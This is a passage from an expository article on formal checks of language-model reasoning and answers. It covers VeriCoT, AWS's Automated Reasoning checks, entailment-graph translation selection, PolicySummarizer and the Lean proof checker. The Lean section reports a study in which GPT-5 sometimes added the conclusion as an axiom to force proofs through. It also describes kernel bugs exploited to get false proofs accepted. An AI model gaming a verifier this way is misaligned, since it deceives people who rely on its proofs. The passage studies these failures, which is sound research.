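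Some newer systems check only for contradictions. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that tracks which answers to a logic puzzle remain possible and rejects any step that conflicts with earlier ones. Suppose three people own a cat, a dog and a fish, and the only clue is that Alice does not have the dog. The program would accept "Alice has the cat", although she might have the fish. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a fabricated claim can pass in this way. In their experiments, the system solved 72% of the puzzles with this checking alone, and all of them with hints about which unknown to settle next and no checking.

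### Why most chains fail

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. A chain passed only if every step did.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (puzzles with stated rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

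Requiring every step to pass is strict. If each of five steps had an independent 85% chance of passing, only 44% of chains would pass. The most common failure was an ungrounded step, which the examples show can be irrelevant to the answer.

The preprint of *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) includes three chains of reasoning that reached the right answer but failed VeriCoT's check. In one, about an animal puzzle, the language model correctly infers from the fact that the mouse eats the tiger that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it also claims that the mouse is the only animal that eats another. VeriCoT found no support for this claim and called the step ungrounded. The puzzle contradicts the claim by stating that the rabbit eats the dog, but the language model had not turned that sentence into a premise, so Z3 could not use it. A verdict of "contradicted" or "ungrounded" therefore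 depends on which parts of the source the language model has translated so far. The model dropped the unnecessary claim when it revised the chain.

In another chain, the checker found a real flaw. The question was whether connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) are suitable for delivering drugs. According to the chain, these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and therefore admit large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction. The expected answer was yes, so checking only the answer would have missed the flaw.

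The third chain failed because it included a remark that there might be "jurisdictional implications" in a tax case, and VeriCoT cannot express "might". The chain passed after the language model deleted the remark. The remark was unnecessary in this case, but a checker that treats expressions of uncertainty as errors favors explanations that omit them.

A chain's failure is weak evidence that its answer is wrong. Failed chains still led to the right answer in about 61% of cases on ProofWriter, 80% on BioASQ and 79% on SARA, calculated by subtracting the chains that passed from the totals.

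### What a pass adds

On ProofWriter, passing the check clearly helped identify correct answers, raising the chance that an answer was correct from 76% to 94%. ProofWriter puzzles state all their facts and rules in short, regular sentences, which are easy to translate and leave little to common sense. The evidence from the other two datasets is much weaker. Three more wrong answers among the about 86 chains that passed on BioASQ would have removed the advantage, as would four more among the about 56 that passed on SARA.

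Feng and colleagues also had the language model revise failed chains using the checker's report. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, and rose from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA. On ProofWriter, the chains that passed only after revision had the right answer about 78% of the time, little better than the average for all chains. The revisions seem to have mostly changed how the model wrote its reasoning, and only occasionally changed its answer.

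Training had a similar effect. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chains that had passed, and its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1%. Training on randomly chosen chains brought no improvement, so the checker selected better examples. They then trained the model further to prefer passing chains to failing ones. Its pass rate rose from 23.2% to 27.8%, but its accuracy rose only to 51.8%.

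A revised chain can pass even when its formulas make little sense. The revised connexin chain is about one kind of pore, Cx43. According to its formulas, Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels and let through every large molecule, connexin hemichannels let through nothing above 1,000 daltons, and every large molecule weighs more than that. The last step is that a Cx43 channel exists. These statements can all be true only if there are no large molecules, just as the rules about mammals could be true only if there were no frogs. The printed premises also do not entail that a Cx43 channel exists, so by VeriCoT's definition the last step should not have passed.

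Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formal version of a chain of reasoning follows from the formal premises. It cannot guarantee that the premises are true or that the formulas match the English. Passing the check also does not show that the explanation is faithful, because the written steps may not match what the model used to choose its answer, as Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) point out in *NSF-CoT*.

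### Premises from common sense

Nearly every chain that passes VeriCoT depends on premises that a language model supplied after reading the step they were supposed to support. A version that could not add premises passed only 3.3% of chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Such low rates are to be expected, because written reasoning nearly always relies on unstated facts, such as how a birth year limits a person's age.

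These statements can be as doubtful as the step itself. In the tax case, one step claims that Section 3306(c)(1) covers all agricultural labour. The language model supplied the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered by that section, and labelled it common sense, although what the section covers is a matter of law. The premise and the claim have the same formula, and any statement entails itself, so the solver's check was trivial. The first step about Charlie was also identical to its premise, but that premise came from the question, where a reader can find it.

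VeriCoT can ask a language model to judge the premises. For a premise from a document, the judge decides whether the document supports it. For a premise from common sense, it decides whether the premise is acceptable and whether the step needs it:

| Dataset | Document supports premise | Common-sense premise acceptable | Common-sense premise necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 96.4% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
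| BioASQ | 87.3% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| SARA | 93.5% | 83.9% | 77.0% |

Feng and colleagues conclude from these figures that the premises are of high quality. But the figures are for single premises, and a chain may need several. If each of three common-sense premises had an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, as on SARA, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time. The figures also come from a language model's assessments. If the judge makes the same error as the model that wrote the chain, it will approve the false premise, and the solver will then correctly derive a false conclusion from it. Giving the model the judge's assessments when it revised its chains also made little difference. Compared with revision based on the solver's results alone, adding the assessments raised the pass rate by 0.5 points on ProofWriter and 3.5 on BioASQ, and lowered it by 2.2 on SARA.

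VeriCoT lists every premise in English with its source, so a person can take over the judge's role. This is much easier than looking for hidden assumptions in the original text. Anyone can confirm that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Deciding whether Section 3306(c)(1) covers all agricultural labour would take someone who knows the tax code, and a reader who sees that premise labelled "common sense" might not ask one.

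## Answers and summaries checked against written rules

In VeriCoT, a language model supplied the premises after reading the step they had to support. A company whose chatbot answers questions about company policies can fix the premises in advance, because the policies are already written down. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a program for this called Automated Reasoning checks. The launch announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's answers follow a company's rules. The solver inside the program does prove things about formulas, but the soundness of more than 99% that Amazon reports for the whole program was measured rather than proved.

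### From a handbook to a verdict

The first stage happens before any customer asks a question. The company uploads a document, such as an employee handbook. The program splits it into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. For a policy on parental leave, F might mean that the employee is full-time, T the number of months worked, and L that the employee is eligible. One rule is then

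Rule 1: (F ∧ T > 12) → L

People can inspect and correct the rules before the chatbot goes into service. The program uses fixed templates to show the rules in English, so no language model can distort them. It also warns of contradictory rules and generates test cases.

The second stage takes place each time the chatbot answers. Language models translate the question and answer into premises and a claim, and a solver tests the claim against the rules. Suppose the handbook also states that nobody else is eligible:

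Rule 2: L → (F ∧ T > 12)

The table adapts examples from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* and from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper behind the program, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

| Employee's question about leave | Chatbot's answer | Premises and claim | Verdict | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | eligible | F, T = 18; L | Valid | Rule 1, and a situation in which the claim is true |
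| Full-time, 3 months | eligible | F, T = 3; L | Invalid | Rule 2, which the claim breaks |
| Two years, hours not stated | eligible | T = 24; L | Satisfiable | a situation in which the claim is true (full-time) and one in which it is false (part-time) |
| Both full-time and part-time | eligible | F, ¬F; L | Impossible | the contradictory premises, and any rules they conflict with |
| Whether "they" can take leave | depends on "their situation" | translations disagree | Translation ambiguous | up to two rival translations, and situations in which they differ |
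| Today's weather | sunny | none | No translations | no rules or situations |
| Many benefits at once | hundreds of connected claims | none | Too complex | no rules or situations |

A claim is Valid if the rules and premises entail it, Invalid if they entail its negation, and Satisfiable if they entail neither. The program first checks for contradictory premises, which it labels Impossible, because they would entail every claim.

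Rule 2 is easy to overlook, but without it the answer to the employee with three months' service would be only Satisfiable, because Rule 1 doesn't cover other employees. An and colleagues give a similar example in which the only policy is that employees with at least a year of service get leave, and they class the answer as Invalid. Most readers would also take that sentence to exclude newer employees, but the exclusion is only implied, so the verdict depends on whether the translation includes it.

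The justification for a Valid verdict lists the rules that prove the claim, so someone can repeat the proof with another program. It explains why the answer follows from the policy, not how the chatbot arrived at it, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. It also covers only what the program translated. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim might pass as Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. Someone would then have to notice the omission by reading the program's list of untranslated text, which will probably include "fake doctor's note".

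An Impossible verdict can reveal a fault in the rules. When An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, one rule denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Another granted a refund to anyone denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated falls under both, so the program returned Impossible and listed the two rules. The policy document gives the general rule first and the exceptions later, and the language model had not connected them. Testing whether the two rules can both be true would have missed the problem, because they can both be true if the airline never denies anyone boarding.

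The paper's main example shows both the value of a solver and the limits of its verdicts. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary price is $35.75, but buying 15 credits for $9 lowers the total to about $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 dismissed the credits and judged the chatbot's answer valid. The solver found the cheaper method, and the program returned Satisfiable, with one situation in which the visitor uses credits and one in which they do not. But the visitor wanted to know whether there was any way to get in, and there is, so the chatbot's answer was wrong. The program's logic has no "all" or "some", so its formulas cannot directly express "there is some way to pay".

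### What "99% soundness" counts

To reduce translation errors, the program has three language models independently translate each question and answer. A solver then compares the meanings of the translations, so differences in wording do not matter. The confidence in a translated claim is the share of translations that support it. By default, all three must agree, or the verdict is Translation ambiguous. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not a misreading that all three share.

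An and colleagues tested the program on questions about 59 documents, using rules that nobody had corrected. They took correct answers from a public dataset and made faulty ones by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory conditions. They also included questions that the documents do not answer. Judging each of the 563 examples three times gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on valid answers and 558 on invalid ones.

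| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

Redundant translation prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. With it, the program failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers (85%).

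In logic, a checker is unsound if it makes even one wrong approval. An and colleagues instead define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Here, 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. A program that never approved anything would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the missed answers.

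For someone who sees a Valid verdict, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6%. That share depends on how many of the chatbot's answers are valid, as well as on the program's error rates. If only half the answers were valid and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of approvals would be wrong.

An and colleagues argue that companies with thousands of conversations a day mainly want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. Failing to approve a correct answer does less harm, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. This priority is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, but the program withheld approval in 89% of the test decisions, so most answers would still need revision or a person's attention.

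Revision can recover some of the missed answers. When a language model revised its answers about policies from six businesses using the program's feedback, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, for which the program returns two situations that show the missing condition. For the employee with two years' service, the chatbot could add "if you work full-time". The same program checked the answers before and after revision, so the increase is not independent evidence that they improved.

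### Why a measured rate is not a proof

The solver's proofs hold in every situation the formulas allow, but the 99.4% figure is for the whole program, including its translations, on one set of test answers. An and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make. A single mistranslation in a company's rules could also cause wrong verdicts on every answer that depends on it, raising that company's error rate far above the average.

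Several hours of careful review of the rules for the Ryanair policy raised the number of valid answers the program approved from 11 to 20 of 44, and cut its wrong approvals from two to none. An and colleagues report the absence of wrong approvals as 100% soundness. But only 18 of the 62 test answers were invalid, and a program that wrongly approves 15% of invalid answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising the rules.

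AWS's advertising is less precise than the paper. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) gives the figure as "up to 99% accuracy", while AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* applies that figure only to unambiguous translations. In the paper's test, the program missed so many valid answers that only 42.4% of all its decisions were right, which is accuracy in the usual sense.

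In its troubleshooting guide, AWS warns customers that a bad translation can produce a wrong Valid, Invalid or Satisfiable verdict, and advises them to check the translation first. In an outside test, *The cure?* (2025), tecRacer got different results when it repeated the same questions. The solver's logic does not change between runs, so the most likely cause is the language models' translations. Customers have told AWS that repeatedly testing and adjusting the rules is the hardest part of building a policy.

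Other limits are practical. The program accepts only US English and cannot check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Companies must split source documents longer than 50,000 characters and add them in parts. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help. The program returns a verdict but doesn't block answers, so a company must set up its own software to act on the verdict.

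### Ordering translations by strength

Agreement between translations is weak evidence that they are right. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, gives an example in which the most common translation is unsafe. A security rule requires every method of a web service to keep a log. Of ten translations by a language model, four mean "if there are any methods, they all keep logs", and three mean "there are methods, and they all keep logs". A vote picks the first meaning, which lets a service with no methods configured pass, although AWS treats that case as a violation.

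Acar and Goldweber ask how someone will use the formula. A company enforcing a rule and a customer relying on it can both use a formula that doesn't match the rule exactly. The company needs a *sufficient* formula, meaning that anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the rule. The customer needs a *necessary* formula, meaning that anything that satisfies the rule also satisfies the formula.

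Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four translations:

| Formula | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| C ∧ J | a certificate that identifies the sender, and a signed token authorizing payments |
| C ∧ A | a certificate, and an approved network address |
| C | a certificate |
| K | any valid credential, such as a password-like key, a token or a certificate |

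A solver arranges the formulas in an entailment graph, with an arrow from each formula to every weaker one it entails. The two strongest formulas, C ∧ J and C ∧ A, both entail C, which entails K. Neither of the two entails the other.

Two searches then move through the graph. The downward search starts with the strongest formulas and looks for the weakest ones that are still sufficient, which form the *sufficient frontier*. To move from a formula u to a weaker formula v, it considers only the situations that v newly allows (v ∧ ¬u) and asks a language model whether they all satisfy the rule. The upward search starts with the weakest formulas and looks for the strongest ones that are still necessary, which form the *necessary frontier*. To move from v up to u, it asks whether the rule guarantees v → u.

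The answers depend on the context. Suppose the service handles credit cards on an open network, where industry standards require proof of authorization for payments. Then an approved address is impractical, and a certificate without a token is not enough. Both searches end at C ∧ J, so there is no ambiguity.

Now suppose instead that regulations require at least two independent layers of authentication. C ∧ J and C ∧ A are both sufficient, but C alone is not. According to Acar and Goldweber, the upward search ends at C. What remains ambiguous is whatever satisfies the necessary frontier but not the sufficient one:

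C ∧ ¬(C ∧ J) ∧ ¬(C ∧ A), which simplifies to C ∧ ¬J ∧ ¬A

This formula describes services that require certificates from everyone but do not require tokens from everyone or approved addresses from everyone. It suggests asking whoever wrote the rule whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or could be something else. The formula also covers a service where some requests have tokens and the rest have approved addresses. Every request then has two layers, but neither sufficient formula holds for all of them.

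In this example, the upward search's step from K to C seems wrong. It relies on the claim that two layers require a certificate, but a token and an approved address are also two layers, and they involve no certificate. A customer who relied on C would be assuming too much. Without that step, the search would stop at K, and the ambiguous region would be larger.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formulas are safe if the language model never approves a false step, and they checked the proofs in Lean. The theorem holds no matter how poor the proposed translations are, and a step that the model wrongly rejects only makes the result more cautious. But whether the model approves false steps must again be measured. In one test it approved 30 steps, of which a solver confirmed 22 and refuted one. The other seven depended on facts that nobody had formalized.

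### Twenty cases and 152 more

Acar and Goldweber tried the method on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed some services that obeyed each rule and some that broke it to see what the rule permitted, then judged the selected formulas. A formula is unsafe if it allows a violation and cautious if it forbids something the rule permits.

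| Method | Matched the expert | Safe but cautious | Unsafe | Chose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency (a language model picks the most typical translation) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model judges each translation separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last method used the same language model as the entailment graph, so the improvement came from asking about small differences between formulas.

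A larger study also included altered versions of the 64 rules, which gave 152 statements with conflicting translations. A language model flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspect, and people inspected them. In three of these, the model guiding the search had approved a false step. One resulting formula accepted "enabled" as the encryption setting, but the system recognizes only "ENABLED", so data could have gone unencrypted.

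In the other ten, none of the proposed translations was adequate. The search should have reported this, but it returned a formula that was too weak, because the software does not check whether the strongest translations are sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions, which gives 149 safe results out of 152. Counting the formulas the software actually returned gives 139 safe results, or 91%.

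Both figures are upper limits, because nobody inspected the selections that the language model did not flag. The model was also more lenient than the expert. In the 20-case study, it accepted 75% of the majority vote's choices, while the expert accepted 44%.

### Summaries of access policies

Translation is less of a problem when the rules are already formal. Cloud customers, for example, write access policies in an exact language that specifies who may read or change which files. The computer follows the policy as written, but people often misread it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) present PolicySummarizer in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*. The tool writes a short description of what a policy allows and checks that description against the policy.

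In one example, a musician wants to publish only the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. The policy allows access to everything, then denies access to everything except those files. PolicySummarizer converts the policy into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the permitted file names, then converts the automaton into a pattern that describes them. The pattern is exact but more than 4,000 characters long. A language model shortens it to one line that means "song files in this folder, or lyrics files in that one".

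The program then uses model counting, which calculates how many file names fit a pattern without listing them. The similarity of the two patterns is

names that fit both patterns / names that fit at least one

If the similarity is below a threshold the user sets, the program rejects the short version and returns the long one. In tests on 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the average similarity was 0.93. 689 summaries matched the policy exactly, and 34 had almost no overlap with it.

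A summary can have a high similarity and still leave out something important. Suppose the musician's summary omitted the lyrics folder, one of only two. The program counts names of up to 100 characters, and the fixed parts of a song's name are two characters shorter than those of a lyrics file, which leaves two more characters free to vary. With 95 printable characters, there are about 95², or 9,025, times as many possible song names as lyrics names, so the similarity would still be about 0.9999. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1 for important reviews, which would reject this summary. Even at that threshold, the check covers only names of up to 100 characters.

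With that threshold, PolicySummarizer offers a stronger guarantee than Automated Reasoning checks can, because the policy it explains is already symbolic and has an exact meaning. The summary is a formal pattern too, so a program can compare the two directly, and a bad suggestion from the language model only makes the summary harder to read. Automated Reasoning checks start from English text, such as a leave handbook, which has no exact meaning until someone chooses a translation, and the solver cannot compare that translation with the English.

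Vatsa and colleagues also tested whether the summaries help people. They asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review policies, first from the original code and then with PolicySummarizer:

| Question | Correct from the code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Which files does the policy allow? | 25 | 41 |
| Name an allowed file outside the intended folder | 29 | 35 |
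| Which files did a change to the policy add? | 18 | 39 |
| Which files did the change remove? | 16 | 38 |

The change rewrote the policy without altering its meaning, so the correct answer to the last two questions was "none". Many participants saw that the code had changed and inferred that the permissions had too. On the question about removed files, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%.

Everyone used PolicySummarizer second, on policies they had already studied, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have produced between 28 and 29 correct answers to the last question, well below 38. They base that estimate on the smallest gain in the table, which they attribute entirely to practice. A second group that saw the summaries first would have tested this more directly.

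## What the proof checker Lean certifies and what it misses

Lean is a proof assistant, like Isabelle. Mathematicians came to depend on it in 2026, when AI models began to write proofs too long for anyone to read. One of these proofs settles the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result a day later. They certified the statement of the theorem as well as the proof, though Lean can check only the proof.

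### How the kernel checks a proof

The following lines prove that the loan program refuses an applicant. As before, N means the applicant supplied no evidence of continuing income, and R means the program refuses. Earlier lines declare N and R as statements.

```
axiom rule : N → R
axiom missing : N
theorem refused : R := rule missing
```

Lean accepts the two axioms without proof. The third line names a theorem, states it after the colon and gives its proof after the `:=`. Lean treats a proof of "if N, then R" as a function that turns any proof of N into a proof of R. To check the third line, it looks up `rule`, which takes a proof of N, and confirms that `missing` is one. So `rule missing` proves R, which is what the theorem states, and Lean accepts it. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, with further rules for definitions and calculations.

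A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each proof. An AI model can use any method to find a proof, because the proof still has to pass the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The kernel takes the axioms as given, however, so it also accepts these four lines:

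```
axiom rule : N → R
axiom missing : N
axiom extra : ¬R
theorem approved : ¬R := extra
```

They prove that the program does not refuse the same applicant. The third line adds this conclusion as an axiom, `extra`, and the fourth cites it. The axioms are now inconsistent, since the first two entail R, but the kernel does not test axioms for consistency. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, which would include `extra` here, but someone who knows the bank's rules would have to notice that it is not one of them.

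In mathematics this inspection is usually short, because most proofs need only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude's proof of the theorem uses only those three. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is more than 2.

Definitions can mislead even an expert. Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0, because every function in Lean must return a value. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The proof is correct for Mathlib's definition of division, and a reader who doesn't know that definition will misunderstand the theorem.

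### When the checker is wrong

Lean has also accepted proofs that it should have rejected. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean accepting a few meaningless lines as a proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of strings. They used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Native evaluation counts as an extra axiom, so a reader who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

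Two bugs in July 2026 did affect the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that a malicious program could use to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. This bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. With the help of AI, Ramana Kumar used the other, more serious bug to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report with a short proof of "False".

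Comparator did not protect against that second bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Another checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Using two checkers therefore helps much more against accidents than against someone trying to get an invalid proof past both.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the two organizations used several checkers, including two that are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, so no code in the original files could interfere. These precautions make a checking error very unlikely.

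### Do language models add the conclusion as an axiom?

A language model that writes both the axioms and the proof could cheat in the way the four lines above show. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, do this. They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval dataset. For each problem, the model had to decide whether the premises prove a conclusion, disprove it or do neither. The model translated the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation.

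In three of the conditions, the model wrote everything in one pass:

- **Baseline:** the model chose its own answer.
- **Directed:** the researchers told it to prove the conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. It could report failure.
- **Nudged:** the same, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without a sample answer that reported failure.

In the fourth condition, the model worked in two stages. It first wrote the axioms and the theorem, leaving the proof blank. Then it received that file, with an instruction not to change the axioms, and filled in the proof. The model could revise up to three times in each stage if Lean reported errors, and Kim and colleagues ran every condition three times. These are the average percentages for the baseline and the two-stage condition:

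| Dataset | Model | Condition | Lean accepted the file | Right answer | Right when the answer was "true" or "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | baseline | 98.2 | 85.3 | 93.8 |
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | two stages | 81.6 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | baseline | 94.6 | 86.6 | 93.9 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | two stages | 85.7 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | GPT-5 | baseline | 99.3 | 72.2 | 98.2 |
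| Multi-LogiEval | GPT-5 | two stages | 89.7 | 59.1 | 90.9 |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | baseline | 97.3 | 70.5 | 96.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | two stages | 95.3 | 65.7 | 82.8 |

The high acceptance rates are weaker evidence of successful proofs than they seem. The sample answer for "uncertain" consisted of axioms and a comment, so a model could submit a file that proved nothing and Lean would still accept it. In the baseline condition, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases.

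Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the one-pass conditions. When told to prove something that did not follow, the models usually reported failure. A model that translated the premises the same way each time could not prove a conclusion both true and false unless the premises were contradictory. On FOLIO, the models proved the conclusion both true and false for 7 to 11 problems per model and condition. Most of these problems were faulty. In one, for example, a premise was that James works in the lab and another was that he does not. After removing the faulty problems, Kim and colleagues were left with at most four.

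A language model also judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and rated 95 of them accurate. A valid proof based on an accurate translation cannot give a wrong answer, so in those 95 cases either the dataset's answer was wrong, the model's stated answer did not match its proof, or the judge missed a mistake. The hint seems to have had some effect, since the judge found inaccurate translations behind 17 of the 49 wrong answers given with the hint and 12 of the 75 given without it.

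There is good evidence that these models rarely forced a proof in an obvious way, but weaker evidence that they rarely made subtle errors. The researchers reviewed 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that it had missed an error in six. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The model mentioned this reading in its written reasoning, but the judge missed the change.

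### What changed with two stages

Separating translation from proof might seem to prevent cheating, because the axioms are already fixed when the model starts the proof. GPT-5 added new ones anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues excluded two that came from faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

| What the model added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
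| Common knowledge that the premises do not state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis | 13 |
| An axiom that made the set contradictory | 12 |
| Another kind of inaccurate axiom | 2 |
| Nothing inaccurate | 2 |

Using common knowledge counts as an error here because the task was to reason only from the stated premises. VeriCoT, however, prompts its language model to add premises from common knowledge, and the repair loops built around Isabelle also depend on such premises.

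For problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, it made an average of 2.06 proof attempts in the runs with added axioms and 1.31 in the runs without. This suggests that it added axioms after failing to find a proof without them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design may have encouraged this, because the model could not go back and correct its translation. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, and its errors were mostly in the translation.

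Problem 177 from FOLIO shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic Games.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise as translated | The US won the most medals in the place Tokyo. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
| Conclusion as translated | The US won the most medals at the event, the last Olympics. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
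| Added in the second stage | the conclusion | nothing |
| Answer | uncertain | true |

GPT-5's translation was accurate, but nothing in it connected a place with an event held there. It needed a rule that whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held won the most at that event. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" because it identified the axiom as illegitimate.

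DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. Its written reasoning included the observation that this reading would have that effect. The dataset's answer is "true", so the inaccurate translation scored a point and the accurate one did not. Comparing the two stages immediately reveals GPT-5's extra axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's error, because that model's axioms never changed. The judge also missed DeepSeek-R1's error.

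Even the missing rule is doubtful, because Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Games. The Soviet Union won the most medals that year, but the rule would give the title to the United States. An accurate formalization would need to record which Games the premise is about, which the English sentence does not specify.

### Catching inaccurate translations

If someone has already written a correct formula, a solver can check whether a new translation is equivalent to it, meaning that each entails the other. Suppose the text is "the parcel weighs more than 5 kg" and a model writes w < 5 instead of w > 5. Both formulas are satisfiable, so checking only whether each can be true would miss the mistake. An equivalence check finds it because a weight of 6 satisfies w > 5 but not w < 5.

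Usually there is no correct formula to compare a translation with. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge translations without one, using formulas for the solver Z3 rather than Lean. During training, Z3 compared each translation with a reference formula and labelled it "equivalent" or "not equivalent". The researchers also made small changes to correct formulas, such as reversing a comparison, and kept the changes that altered the meaning but not the solver's verdict. After training, the judge sees only the English problem and the translation, and returns the probability that they match.

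The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen accurate translation above a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 950 translations, 260 inaccurate | Learned judge | 0.961 |
| | Agreement among five samples | 0.863 |
| | Solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| 488 translations, 184 inaccurate | Learned judge | 0.950 |
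| | Structural similarity to a reference formula | 0.835 |
| | FormalAlign, an earlier measure of alignment | 0.752 |
| | Round-trip translation | 0.578 |

Round-trip translation turns the formula back into English and compares the result with the original. It did little better than guessing, perhaps because two sentences look very similar when the only difference is that one says "more" and the other "less". The solver's verdict scored exactly 0.5 because the test was designed so that the inaccurate translations gave the same verdict as the correct formula.

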